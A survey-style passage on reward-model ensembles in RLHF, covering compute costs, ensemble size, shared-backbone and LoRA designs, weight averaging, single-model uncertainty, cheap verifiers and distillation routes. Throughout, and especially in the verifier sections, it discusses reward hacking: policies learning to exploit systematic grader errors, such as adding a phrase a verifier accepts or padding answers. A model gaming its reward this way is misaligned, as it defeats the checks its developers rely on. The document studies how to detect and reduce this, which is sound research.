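With serverless scoring, adding a reward model to the ensemble costs about as much as the computation it performs. An operator can try seven models for a few hundred steps and then return to three without reserving GPUs for either setup. This requires a platform with enough spare GPUs to handle bursts of demand. Gao and colleagues used an internal platform at Alibaba, and they say the benefit disappears without such elastic capacity.

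### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model writes a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that generative models often judge reasoning better than conventional ones built on the same base model, but usually take longer.

A judge of the policy's size that writes J tokens about a response of T tokens needs about 2N(T + J) operations. If its critique is twice as long as the response, scoring takes 6NT operations instead of 2NT. In a run with no critic and one update, the total is 16NT with one such judge and 40NT with five. This is a 150% increase, compared with 67% for conventional reward models.

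The effect on time is worse because the judge, like the policy, writes one token at a time. Five judges on separate GPUs can write their critiques simultaneously, but none can judge the last response until the policy has finished it, and the update can't start until the slowest critique is done. If each judge is about as large as the policy and writes about as much, running five of them one after another on the policy's GPUs could make the writing phase up to six times as long.

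Critiques therefore add the most compute, relative to generating the response, when responses are short and critiques are long. When the policy writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, a critique of a few hundred adds relatively little, although the judge still has to read everything it assesses.

A reward model that scores every step of the reasoning can also use a lot of compute, even if it writes no critique. If it rereads the response from the beginning after each of 20 equal steps, it reads 10.5 times as many tokens as a model that scores only the finished response. Storing intermediate results between steps avoids most of this rereading, and some models score all the steps in a single pass. An operator should check how a member scores steps before multiplying its compute by k.

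#### Agents and visual work

Judging an agent may take dozens of model calls. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles. Two roles produce a text record of each step from the screenshots. The third reads the record and can query the fourth about individual screenshots, for up to eight rounds, before it gives a verdict.

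For a 30-step attempt, that means 60 calls to write the record and up to about 16 more to reach a verdict. Five independent judges could need 380 calls. If they shared one record and repeated only the final stage, they would need about 140, but a mistake in the record would affect all five verdicts. Wan and colleagues reduce the delay for their single judge by writing the record during the attempt, while the policy's GPUs are idle and the computer carries out the policy's actions. An ensemble could use the same idle time if its judges can keep up with the agent.

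*CogEvol* trained policies with GRPO on 8 to 16 H800s to produce slides and interactive web pages. With only 64 rollouts per batch, computing rewards took most of the running time. Before judges that read images could assess the results, the system had to turn each slide into an image, and load each web page in a browser and operate its controls.

Adding judges there would not repeat all of that work, since every judge can use the same images and browser results. How much another judge would add to the scoring time depends on how much of that time the judges themselves take, which *CogEvol* doesn't report. Its judges also weren't an ensemble in the usual sense, because they assessed different qualities, such as appearance and content.

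### How many members to use

Coste and colleagues found a noticeable performance gap between ensembles of three and four reward models, for both reranking and PPO, but little difference in most cases between four and five. They suggest using four or five and expect diminishing returns beyond that. This comparison, which used the noisy labels, is the most direct evidence on ensemble size, but its results may not hold for more varied members or for human labels.

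Adding a fourth full-size member to an ensemble of three increases the operations per rollout by 12.5%, assuming no critic and one update. If all the members are a tenth of that size, the increase is about 2%. Compute is therefore a good reason to stop at three large members, but it hardly matters when the members are small.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a 1/√k bound for averaged rewards, which also implies diminishing returns. Operators can't use it to choose k, because it includes an unknown constant that depends on the KL penalty and applies to the ideal policy for the averaged reward, not to one that PPO or GRPO produces. The bound also doesn't cover ensembles that combine rewards by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty.

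The following table shows how error and computation change as members are added. The two middle columns give the typical error of the average score, relative to one member's, for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the typical relative error of the variance estimate, which is √(2/(k − 1)) with k members and normally distributed scores. The operation counts assume full-size members, no critic and one update.

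| Members | Operations (NT) | Error of the mean, independent | Error of the mean, correlation 0.5 | Error of the variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| 3 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 100% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 82% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 47% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 32% |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five members to twenty raises the operations per rollout by 150% but hardly improves the average. Adding still more members can't bring the average's error below 0.71. Spending money on making the members' errors less correlated would probably help more than spending it on more copies.

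A variance penalty gives more reason to add members, because five scores give a poor estimate of disagreement. Reducing the typical error of the variance estimate to 20% would take 51 members. The standard deviation is easier to estimate, with a relative error of roughly 35% for five members, which is another reason to use it in the penalty.

These errors don't simply average out over a long run, because the same five members score every rollout. If they agree too closely about one kind of response, they will do so each time the policy produces it, and training can then push the policy toward that kind of response. Ono and colleagues' disagreement penalty may have done badly on summaries partly because it relied on only three members, which gave a crude estimate of disagreement. But a rough estimate can still be useful. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of penalty weights worked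 with their small ensembles.

When the ensemble uses the minimum of its members' scores, adding members also makes the reward more conservative. If the members' scores for a response vary independently around a common average, the lowest of three is typically 0.85 standard deviations below that average, the lowest of five 1.16 below, and the lowest of twenty 1.87 below. Changing the number of members, k, therefore acts much like changing a penalty coefficient, and an operator who adds members may need to retune the KL term.

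Four or five members are a reasonable starting point when they are much smaller than the policy or can run on otherwise idle GPUs. With full-size members or judges that write long critiques, an operator should first test whether the second and third members catch errors that the first one misses. This test takes little compute because it only requires scoring saved rollouts from an earlier run, with no further training of the policy.

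## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble needs more memory and compute mainly because it stores and runs k full language models. To reduce this, the members can share most of their weights, or a developer can merge them into one model. Other methods use no ensemble and estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

### Members that share a backbone

A reward model consists of a language model, called the backbone, and a small scoring layer, called the head. If the backbone has M parameters and the head has L, an ensemble of k separate reward models has k(M + L) parameters. If the members share one backbone and differ only in their heads, the ensemble has M + kL parameters.

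Members can also differ through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to some of the backbone's weight matrices. Each member trains its own adapter and head while the backbone stays frozen. With A parameters per adapter, the ensemble has M + kL + kA parameters.

The original Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A head for it has about 4,000 parameters, and a typical small adapter (rank 8, on two matrices per layer) has 4.2 million. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up:

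| Design | Parameters | k = 3 | k = 5 | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate members | k(M + L) | 42 GB | 70 GB | k |
| Heads on a shared backbone | M + kL | 14 GB | 14 GB | 1 |
| LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | 14.03 GB | 14.04 GB | k |

LoRA saves memory but almost no computation, so the last column doesn't follow from the parameter counts. An adapter changes the internal states from the first layer it modifies, so the backbone has to process the response again for every member. In a GRPO run with no critic and a backbone as large as the policy, five LoRA members bring the total to 20NT operations per rollout, the same as five separate members. Five heads keep it at about 12NT, the same as one reward model.

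Extra heads on a shared backbone need almost no extra compute, but they can differ only in how they weigh the same features. If the backbone represents a sound proof and a fluent imitation in the same way, every head gives both the same score. Linear heads on a frozen backbone also tend to converge to similar weights, because the preference loss is convex in those weights. Under plain gradient descent, each step on a preference pair changes a head's weights by a multiple of h(y⁺) − h(y⁻), the difference between the two responses' features. The heads keep their random initial differences only in directions that the preference data never cover.

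Those leftover differences are useful because they make the heads' scores diverge on responses with unfamiliar features. *RewardUQ* uses small neural networks as heads and adds a loss term that pulls each head toward its own starting weights, which should help keep their weights different.

The aggregation rule matters here too. If the heads are linear, the mean of their scores is

(1/k) Σ (wᵢ · h) = (average of the wᵢ) · h

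The mean of the heads' scores equals the score of a single head with averaged weights, so an operator who uses the mean can merge the heads after training without changing the result. Keeping them separate is worthwhile only for the minimum, the median or an uncertainty penalty.

#### Three designs with a 7-billion-parameter backbone

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the three designs using three members and Llama-7B for both the policy and the reward models. GPT-4 judged how often the answers beat those of a GPT-3 baseline. In best-of-n with 50, 100 and 200 samples, separate members and LoRA members did best. In PPO, the researchers could not load three separate members, and LoRA members did best among the designs they could run. The ensembles consistently beat a single reward model in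 both best-of-n and PPO.

The main comparison used the mean, which made the shared heads equivalent to a single head at scoring time. Any gain over a single reward model must therefore come from how the heads were trained. A penalty based on the standard deviation performed about as well as the mean.

The paper also gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. LoRA members averaged 4.35, shared heads 4.20 and separate members 4.16. Zhang and colleagues describe the policies in this table as trained with PPO, but they could not run separate members in PPO, and they do not explain the separate-member score in the main text. That score may come from best-of-n or from a PPO run with a different set-up, so it is poor evidence that LoRA members beat separate ones in reinforcement learning. The difference of 0.19 between LoRA and separate members is also about the size of the combined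 uncertainty in the two scores, and the table has no row for a single reward model.

The LoRA members also had a different training schedule. Adapters alone did badly on a backbone not yet trained to predict rewards, so training began with fine-tuning the whole shared model on a noisy preference dataset. The adapters and heads were then trained on human preferences. Some of LoRA's advantage may come from training on the human data last. A LoRA ensemble also still needs one full fine-tuning run for the first stage, unless the developer starts from an existing reward model.

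#### Three heads against three models

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, ran an ensemble of separate reward models in PPO by using smaller models. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model measured quality. PPO with one reward model overoptimized. They also tested three reward heads on a shared backbone against three separate reward models, taking the lowest of the three rewards in both cases. The two ensembles reached similar gold rewards, averaged over three seeds.

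The shared model also took much less compute to train. It needed one pass of the preference data through a backbone, while the full ensemble needed nine, three for each separate member.

This is the best evidence that heads can replace separate members in training, but the test was lenient. The gold model came from the same OPT family as the reward models, so it might have missed errors common to the family. The full ensemble also had only three members, and Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap between three and four. Gleave and Irving had earlier found that disagreement among heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used summarization tasks, while their own questions were more open-ended.

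The starting model may matter more than any of these choices. In *RewardUQ*'s comparison, model size and initialization had the largest effects, and most earlier studies would probably have done better starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling. A developer who can download such a model can make this improvement with little extra compute.

### Averaging the weights

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) merges the ensemble members into a single reward model. It fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders, then averages their parameters. The merged model is the size of one member and scores a response in one pass, however many copies were averaged.

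Averaging usually fails for networks trained from scratch, because the score isn't linear in the weights. Fine-tuned copies of the same model stay close together, and over short distances the score is nearly linear:

score from the averaged weights ≈ average of the members' scores

Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries written by policies whose outputs were not in the reward models' training data. Averaging the weights was about as accurate as averaging the scores, and sometimes slightly more accurate. They attribute the advantage to mislabeled training pairs. Each copy memorizes these differently, and averaging the weights reduces the effect of that memorization more than averaging the scores does.

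In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same large PaLM model labeled the preference data and judged this comparison, so any bias it has would count as quality. The comparison also didn't include a full ensemble. A separate training plot compares averages of two, six and ten reward models with an ordinary ensemble, but that ensemble has only two members. Averaging more reward models delayed the decline in quality but did not rule it out.

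Weight averaging requires all the copies to share their pretraining, which rules out members from different model families and the separately pretrained members that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The developer must also still do every fine-tuning run. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute, but accuracy was lower.

The averaged model returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize and no minimum to take. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up the distribution of rewards in exchange for robustness. This loss matters little to an operator who would have used the mean anyway. An operator who wants to use disagreement as a warning sign can keep the original copies and run them on a small sample of rollouts. Scoring 1% of rollouts with five copies adds 5% to the compute needed to score with the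 averaged model.

### Uncertainty from one reward model

A linear head computes the reward as w · h, where h is the response's feature vector from the last layer. Ordinary training produces a single w, while a Bayesian last layer keeps a Gaussian distribution over the values of w that fit the preference data reasonably well. Each response then gets a mean reward and a variance, hᵀΣh, where Σ is the distribution's covariance matrix. The variance is in effect the disagreement among an ensemble of infinitely many heads.

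*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses a closely related measure in a training method called AdvPO. It adds up the features of every response in the preference data:

G = λI + Σ h hᵀ, with uncertainty proportional to √(hᵀ G⁻¹ h)

Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there are only two features, λ is 1, and all 99 responses in the data have features (1, 0). G then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response with features (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) gets 1, even if the head gives both the same score.

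The calculation takes little compute. For a width of 4,096, multiplying by the matrix takes about 34 million operations per response, while a 7-billion-parameter backbone needs 14 billion operations to read a single token. But the method needs the last-layer features and the preference data, and third-party reward models are often released without that data.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) fits a Gaussian around the trained LoRA weights after ordinary reward model training, so the uncertainty covers more than the reward head. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

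These measures may catch some errors that an ensemble misses. The ensemble members in Eisenstein et al. could all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and disagree little, whereas hᵀΣh grows with distance from the data along directions the data rarely cover. However, hᵀΣh can still miss a hack whose backbone features resemble those in the data.

#### A comparison in training

Ono and colleagues compared AdvPO with the three-member ensemble penalty and with their own method, SignCert-PO, which also uses one reward model. For each rollout, SignCert-PO calculates how far the head's weights would have to move to turn a positive advantage negative, or the reverse:

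Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Rollouts whose sign is easy to flip count for less, and those with Δ below ε count in the opposite direction.

These are the win rates against reference responses at the end of training:

| Task and policy | Three with a penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
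| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat the ensemble in every row of the table, and AdvPO beat it in four. Some of the margins are small, several results come from one run, and the ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, training with no safeguard did as well as anything in the table, at 66.9%. SignCert-PO also depends on a KL penalty, and the gold reward collapsed when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001.

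A single reward model isn't always faster than an ensemble. On the two policies that Ono and colleagues timed, each AdvPO step took 46 to 52% longer than a step with the ensemble, because AdvPO changes the optimization itself. SignCert-PO and the ensemble, whose members were small, both took about as long as ordinary training.

#### Caution in reranking

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a second, smaller network. They call the method caution. They sample ordinary responses from the policy and train the small network to predict one of the reward model's hidden layers on those responses. At inference, they score each candidate by

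reward − λ · (prediction error)²

A large error from the small network suggests that the response is unlike those it was trained on. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels. Scoring a response this way adds compute of the same order as running the reward model once.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and 512 samples per problem, the selected answers were correct this often:

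| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The gain of 9.6 points on GSM8K is partly due to the choice of 512 samples, where reward hacking was worst. The reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best sample count, so an operator who stopped there would have lost only about two points and generated fewer samples.

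On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and using caution alone worked best, which meant choosing the most typical response. This helps when the reward model is badly wrong, but it can't identify an unusually good answer. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th.

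Larger predictor networks reproduced the hidden layer with about half the error but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also reproduced it well for unusual responses.

Yu and colleagues tested caution only in best-of-n and did not compare it with an ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the policy would be rewarded over thousands of updates for keeping the small network's prediction error low, and it might find bad responses that do so. The penalty would also discourage real improvements that are new, much as a KL term does.

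### What each substitute needs

The table below shows where researchers have tested each design and what an operator needs from the reward model. It also shows the compute needed for scoring relative to one reward model, assuming three members or heads for designs that have several.

| Design | Scoring cost | Tested in | Needed from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate members | 3 | Both modes | Scores only |
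| Shared backbone, several heads | 1 | Both modes | Weights, to train the heads |
| LoRA members | 3 | Both modes | Weights, to train the adapters |
| Weight averaging | 1 | Both modes | Weights of every copy |
| Bayesian uncertainty | Just over 1, for a last layer | Both modes | Internal features or gradients, and preference data |
| SignCert-PO | About 1 | Training | Head and last-layer features |
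| Caution | Up to about 2 | Reranking | Hidden states |

SignCert-PO can't be used for reranking, because it changes the weight of each rollout in an update and reranking has no updates. The other designs produce an ordinary score, so they could in principle be used for either reranking or training.

An operator whose reward models are behind an API that returns only a number can't use any of the substitutes, and can only query several separate members or use a single one. Open-weight reward models allow all the substitutes, although Bayesian methods also require the preference data or a reasonable stand-in.

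### Whether one cheap scorer is enough

A simpler way to save money is to use one inexpensive scorer and accept its mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. A language model, the verifier, checked each response against a list of criteria, and the weighted results became the reward in GRPO.

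Training the 8-billion-parameter policy with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B as verifier gave scores averaging one point out of 100 below those from the best verifier in each comparison. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of three frontier models that evaluated the trained policies. A rule that usually picked an even cheaper verifier lost 2.7 points on average, but 6.2 on the full medical test.

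Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with the frontier graders because it would have cost too much, so they compared cheap verifiers only with others they could afford, including the fairly expensive Grok 4.20. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it had done.

#### Random and systematic errors

The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends on nothing about the prompt or response except whether the response is actually correct. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, which a policy can learn to produce.

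If a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate of ρ⁻, both at random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If 20% of correct answers are marked wrong and 20% of wrong answers are marked correct, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The signal is weaker, but correct answers still earn more, and training averages out the noise over many rollouts.

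Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept any answer containing a certain phrase. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, the error rate on wrong answers is only 1%. But a policy that solves half its problems gets an average reward of 0.5 by trying to solve them and 1 by adding the phrase, so training will push it toward adding the phrase.

Experiments on arithmetic tasks support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that systematically rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but systematically accepting some wrong ones led to outcomes ranging from a lower plateau to a collapse in performance. The errors in these experiments were artificial, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that a deployed test suite accepts. It notes that such errors persist for a given task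 instead of varying at random.

A checker that accepts wrong answers also limits how much reranking can help. If 10% of a policy's answers are correct, and the checker passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only 69% of the answers that pass are correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes but doesn't raise that share.

#### What the cheap-verifier experiments cover

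An earlier study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye randomly flipped up to 20% of coding test results, and performance stayed within about a point of the clean run. They cautioned that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases." The newer experiments use real verifiers, so they include whatever systematic errors those verifiers have. But Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of responses rather than on the policies' outputs as the policies changed, and they ran no dedicated test for exploitable biases or reward hacking.

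In these results, agreement with the frontier graders wasn't enough to tell a good verifier from a harmful one. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those graders equally well, each with an F1 score of 0.76 (F1 combines precision and recall). The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma scored 0.34. The one trained with Qwen3 8B, which was grading successors of its own starting model, scored 0.08, half the untrained policy's score. The cause is unknown.

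Responses to the legal and financial questions also grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, whichever verifier provided the reward. The added text could be useful detail or padding that the verifiers score highly. We can't tell which from the frontier graders' scores, because those graders may reward padding too.

The study is a good reason not to buy an ensemble, or an expensive grader, just to reduce random errors. It doesn't show that one cheap scorer is safe against the systematic errors an ensemble is meant to catch. At the study's prices, an ensemble of Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT oss 20B could grade 1,000 medical tasks for $1.30, about 1% of what Claude Opus 4.6 costs. Plesner and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble, and because two of its three models are Gemma models, their scores might be less independent than they appear.

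## Paying per query or once in training, and the routes between

Reranking with an ensemble takes extra compute on every query, because the operator has to generate and score additional samples. If the operator trains against the ensemble instead, the extra compute goes into rollouts during the run, and each later query takes no more compute than an ordinary answer. Which takes less compute overall depends mainly on how many queries the policy will answer before the operator replaces it.

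### The break-even point

Reranking 16 samples with five members of the policy's size takes 192NT operations, which is 190NT more than a plain answer. Reinforcement learning with the same members takes 20NT per rollout, assuming no critic and one update. A run of one million rollouts therefore takes as much compute as reranking about 105,000 queries:

1,000,000 × 20 / 190 ≈ 105,000

A service that receives one query per second reaches the break-even point in 29 hours. If the developer would do the training run anyway with a single reward model, only the four extra ensemble members count toward the added compute. They add 8NT per rollout, so the break-even point falls to about 42,000 queries.

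The table repeats the calculation for other settings, always with five members and one million rollouts.

| Samples per query | Size of each member | Extra operations per query | Break-even, whole run | Break-even, four extra members only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Same as policy | 46NT | 435,000 | 174,000 |
| 16 | Same as policy | 190NT | 105,000 | 42,000 |
| 64 | Same as policy | 766NT | 26,000 | 10,000 |
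| 4 | A tenth | 10NT | 1,100,000 | 80,000 |
| 16 | A tenth | 46NT | 239,000 | 17,000 |
| 64 | A tenth | 190NT | 58,000 | 4,200 |

Shrinking the members greatly reduces the compute needed for reranking but cuts a training run's compute by less than half, so the break-even point for the whole run rises. It falls in the last column because four small extra members add very little compute to a run that is happening anyway. A training algorithm with a critic and four updates takes 64NT per rollout, which raises the second row's 105,000 to 337,000.

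These figures are based on the assumption that rollouts and live answers have the same length. They also give all operations equal weight, although an operation costs more during generation. If it cost five times as much, the 105,000 would fall only to about 90,000. Training the ensemble members doesn't affect the comparison, because both modes require it.

Failed and repeated runs matter more. Ono and colleagues tried six KL coefficients with their smaller policies, and six runs of a million rollouts each would raise the break-even point to about 632,000 queries. The developer also has to train again whenever they want different behaviour. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that reranking then needs only an updated reward model, while a trained policy needs retraining. A developer who retrains every month needs about 3,500 queries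 a day to break even before the next run.

The break-even point also doesn't measure quality. Best-of-16 moves the outputs by at most 1.84 nats, whereas training can move them much further, which may improve or worsen them. Eisenstein and colleagues got much higher scores from training, but note that best-of-n tends to do better when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. An operator who needs only a modest improvement may prefer reranking even well past the break-even point.

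### Fine-tuning on the responses an ensemble selected

Some routes change the policy's weights without a reinforcement learning loop. The simplest is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the developer reranks n responses to each training prompt and then fine-tunes the policy on the top-ranked ones. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which needs only prompts and target responses. The aim is for a single sample from the fine-tuned policy to be roughly as good as the response reranking would pick from n samples. Researchers call this best-of-n distillation, a name that also covers more complex methods.

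With 16 samples and five full-size ensemble members, selecting a response takes 192NT of compute, and one training pass over that response takes 6NT. Selecting responses for 10,000 prompts and training on them therefore takes about as much compute as reranking 10,400 live queries, and a tenth as much as the million-rollout run. An operator that already reranks live traffic may have the selected responses in its logs, in which case it needs only the 6NT per response for training.

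The fine-tuned policy doesn't fully match reranking, though. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show what the supervised step optimizes. Let π_BoN be the distribution of responses that best-of-n returns. Its divergence from the policy π is

KL(π_BoN ‖ π) = average of [log π_BoN(y|x) − log π(y|x)] over selected responses y

Only the second term depends on π, so imitating the selected responses minimizes this divergence. It heavily penalizes a policy for missing any response that best-of-n might return, but only lightly for leaving probability on worse ones. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), penalizes bad responses more. In a news summarization experiment with best-of-8, Sessa and colleagues found that a policy trained only by imitation earned lower reward than policies trained on the reverse divergence or a mixture of both divergences.

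*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) combines imitating the best of n responses with a preference loss on the best and worst. The resulting policy came closer to true best-of-n than imitation alone and had a much higher win rate for a given amount of unwanted change. Finding the worst response takes no extra compute because the ensemble has already scored it.

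#### Repeating the rounds

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of training, even with perfect imitation, makes the policy only as good as best-of-n from the starting policy. To improve it further, the developer has to sample from the fine-tuned policy, score the new responses and train again.

Repeated rounds of training multiply the effective n, because the best of n responses from a policy that already imitates best-of-n is equivalent to the best of n² from the original policy. With perfect imitation, three rounds of best-of-16 would match best-of-4,096 while drawing only 48 samples per prompt. Sessa and colleagues found that single-round training with n of 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, while repeated rounds with n of 2 or 4 continued to improve.

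The protection against reward hacking weakens just as quickly. If every ensemble member overrates an error, one round of best-of-16 can make that error at most 16 times as common. After three perfect rounds, such an error could go from one in 10,000 responses to about a third of them.

The full method in *BOND*, which Google used for its Gemma 1.1 models, needs a reinforcement learning loop. For each prompt, it draws one response from the current policy and two from an anchor, a running average of the policy's earlier weights. The policy is trained to imitate the higher-scoring anchor response, and its own response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. Because only the order of the scores matters, a response that scores far above the anchor responses gets the same reward as one that scores slightly above them. Sessa and colleagues conjecture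 that a related rank-based reward is more robust to reward hacking, but they used one reward model and didn't compare it with an ensemble.

A developer can also keep reranking at inference and train the policy to produce good sets of candidates to rerank. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this can take a prohibitive amount of compute, because every update needs n new samples. With 16 samples and five full-size members, generating and scoring them takes 192NT per prompt, compared with 12NT for one ordinary rollout. The operator still has to run the reranking on every live query.

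### Preference training with stored scores

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses instead of single targets. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with each score replaced by β log(π/π₀). This works because the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). For that policy, β log(π/π₀) equals the reward up to a constant, which cancels when the loss subtracts one score in the pair from the other.

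An ensemble can supply the labels for DPO by deciding which of two sampled responses is better. The developer computes and stores the ensemble's scores before training, so the members don't have to run alongside the trainer. With five full-size members, the first run takes 20NT operations per response, the same as GRPO. Further runs can reuse the responses and scores, and if the developer also stores the starting policy's probabilities, each takes only 6NT per response. Trying seven values of β would take 56NT per response in total, compared with 140NT for seven GRPO runs of the same size.

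#### Measured scoring times

*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how long these stages took for 7-billion-parameter models on 16 V100 GPUs. The dataset had about 76,000 dialogues with two responses each. Training a reward model took 2 hours 26 minutes, scoring every response took 27 minutes, and one pass of DPO took 6 hours 56 minutes. Scoring took 6.5% as long as training the policy. On a dataset with six responses per prompt, scoring took 55 minutes, and training with RRHF (an earlier method that learns from ranked responses) took about 20 hours.

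Five such members would need 2 hours 15 minutes to score the first dataset, about a third of the DPO time. Training all five would take over 12 hours, longer than training the policy. On this route, most of an ensemble's compute time therefore goes to training the reward models, which a developer can avoid by downloading suitable ones.

Wang and colleagues used the stored scores to weight each pair's loss, multiplying it by the gap between the pair's two rewards, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Clear preferences therefore counted for more than near ties. On the dialogue data, the weighted version of DPO won 41.7% of comparisons and lost 37.3%, as judged by a majority vote of three language models, which is a small gain. They tested single reward models, but an ensemble could also supply the scores and shrink the gap when its members disagree.

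Weighting also works without pairs. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tune on responses weighted by exp(r/β), divided by a normalizing constant for the prompt. When β is small, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring responses, much as in rejection sampling. They report training more than five times as fast as GRPO with comparable or better results. But they estimate the constant by scoring each prompt with every response in the batch, including responses to other prompts. With a batch of eight and five ensemble members, that takes 40 scores per prompt rather than five.

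#### Matching the ensemble's margins

A label records which response is better but not by how much. With only one label for a pair, the DPO loss continues to fall as the policy makes the preferred response relatively more likely, so there is no natural stopping point. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, instead train the policy to match the reward model's margin:

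loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²

Here m is the same quantity as in DPO, with y₁ and y₂ in place of y⁺ and y⁻. If the margin is 2 and β is 1, the loss reaches zero when training has multiplied the odds of y₁ against y₂ by e², or about 7.4. If a reward model adds the same constant to both scores, the constant cancels out. The pairs need no human labels, so the developer can use as many sampled responses as the ensemble can score.

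For an ensemble, Fisch and colleagues aim to maximize the policy's improvement over the starting policy, as measured by the member that gives the lowest estimate of that improvement. They compute the loss above for each of five members and train on the smallest of the five losses in each batch. This alone would be lenient, since the policy only has to match the member it already fits best. An added term, γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), makes the method cautious by favouring the member that the policy can match with the smallest change from the starting policy.

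They tested this on Reddit summaries, using training sets with a deliberate length bias, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Each ensemble member learned from a subset with a different length bias. When the training data favoured short summaries, the ensemble generally beat DPO and every method with a single reward model. When the data strongly favoured long summaries, matching a single reward model worked best.

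The researchers knew the bias and chose ensemble members that differed on it, an advantage real developers usually lack. An ensemble of several checkpoints from one training run gave no gain. On a dialogue task with no added bias, the five-member ensemble beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. Training to match a single reward model tied with DPO, with each winning 48.2%.

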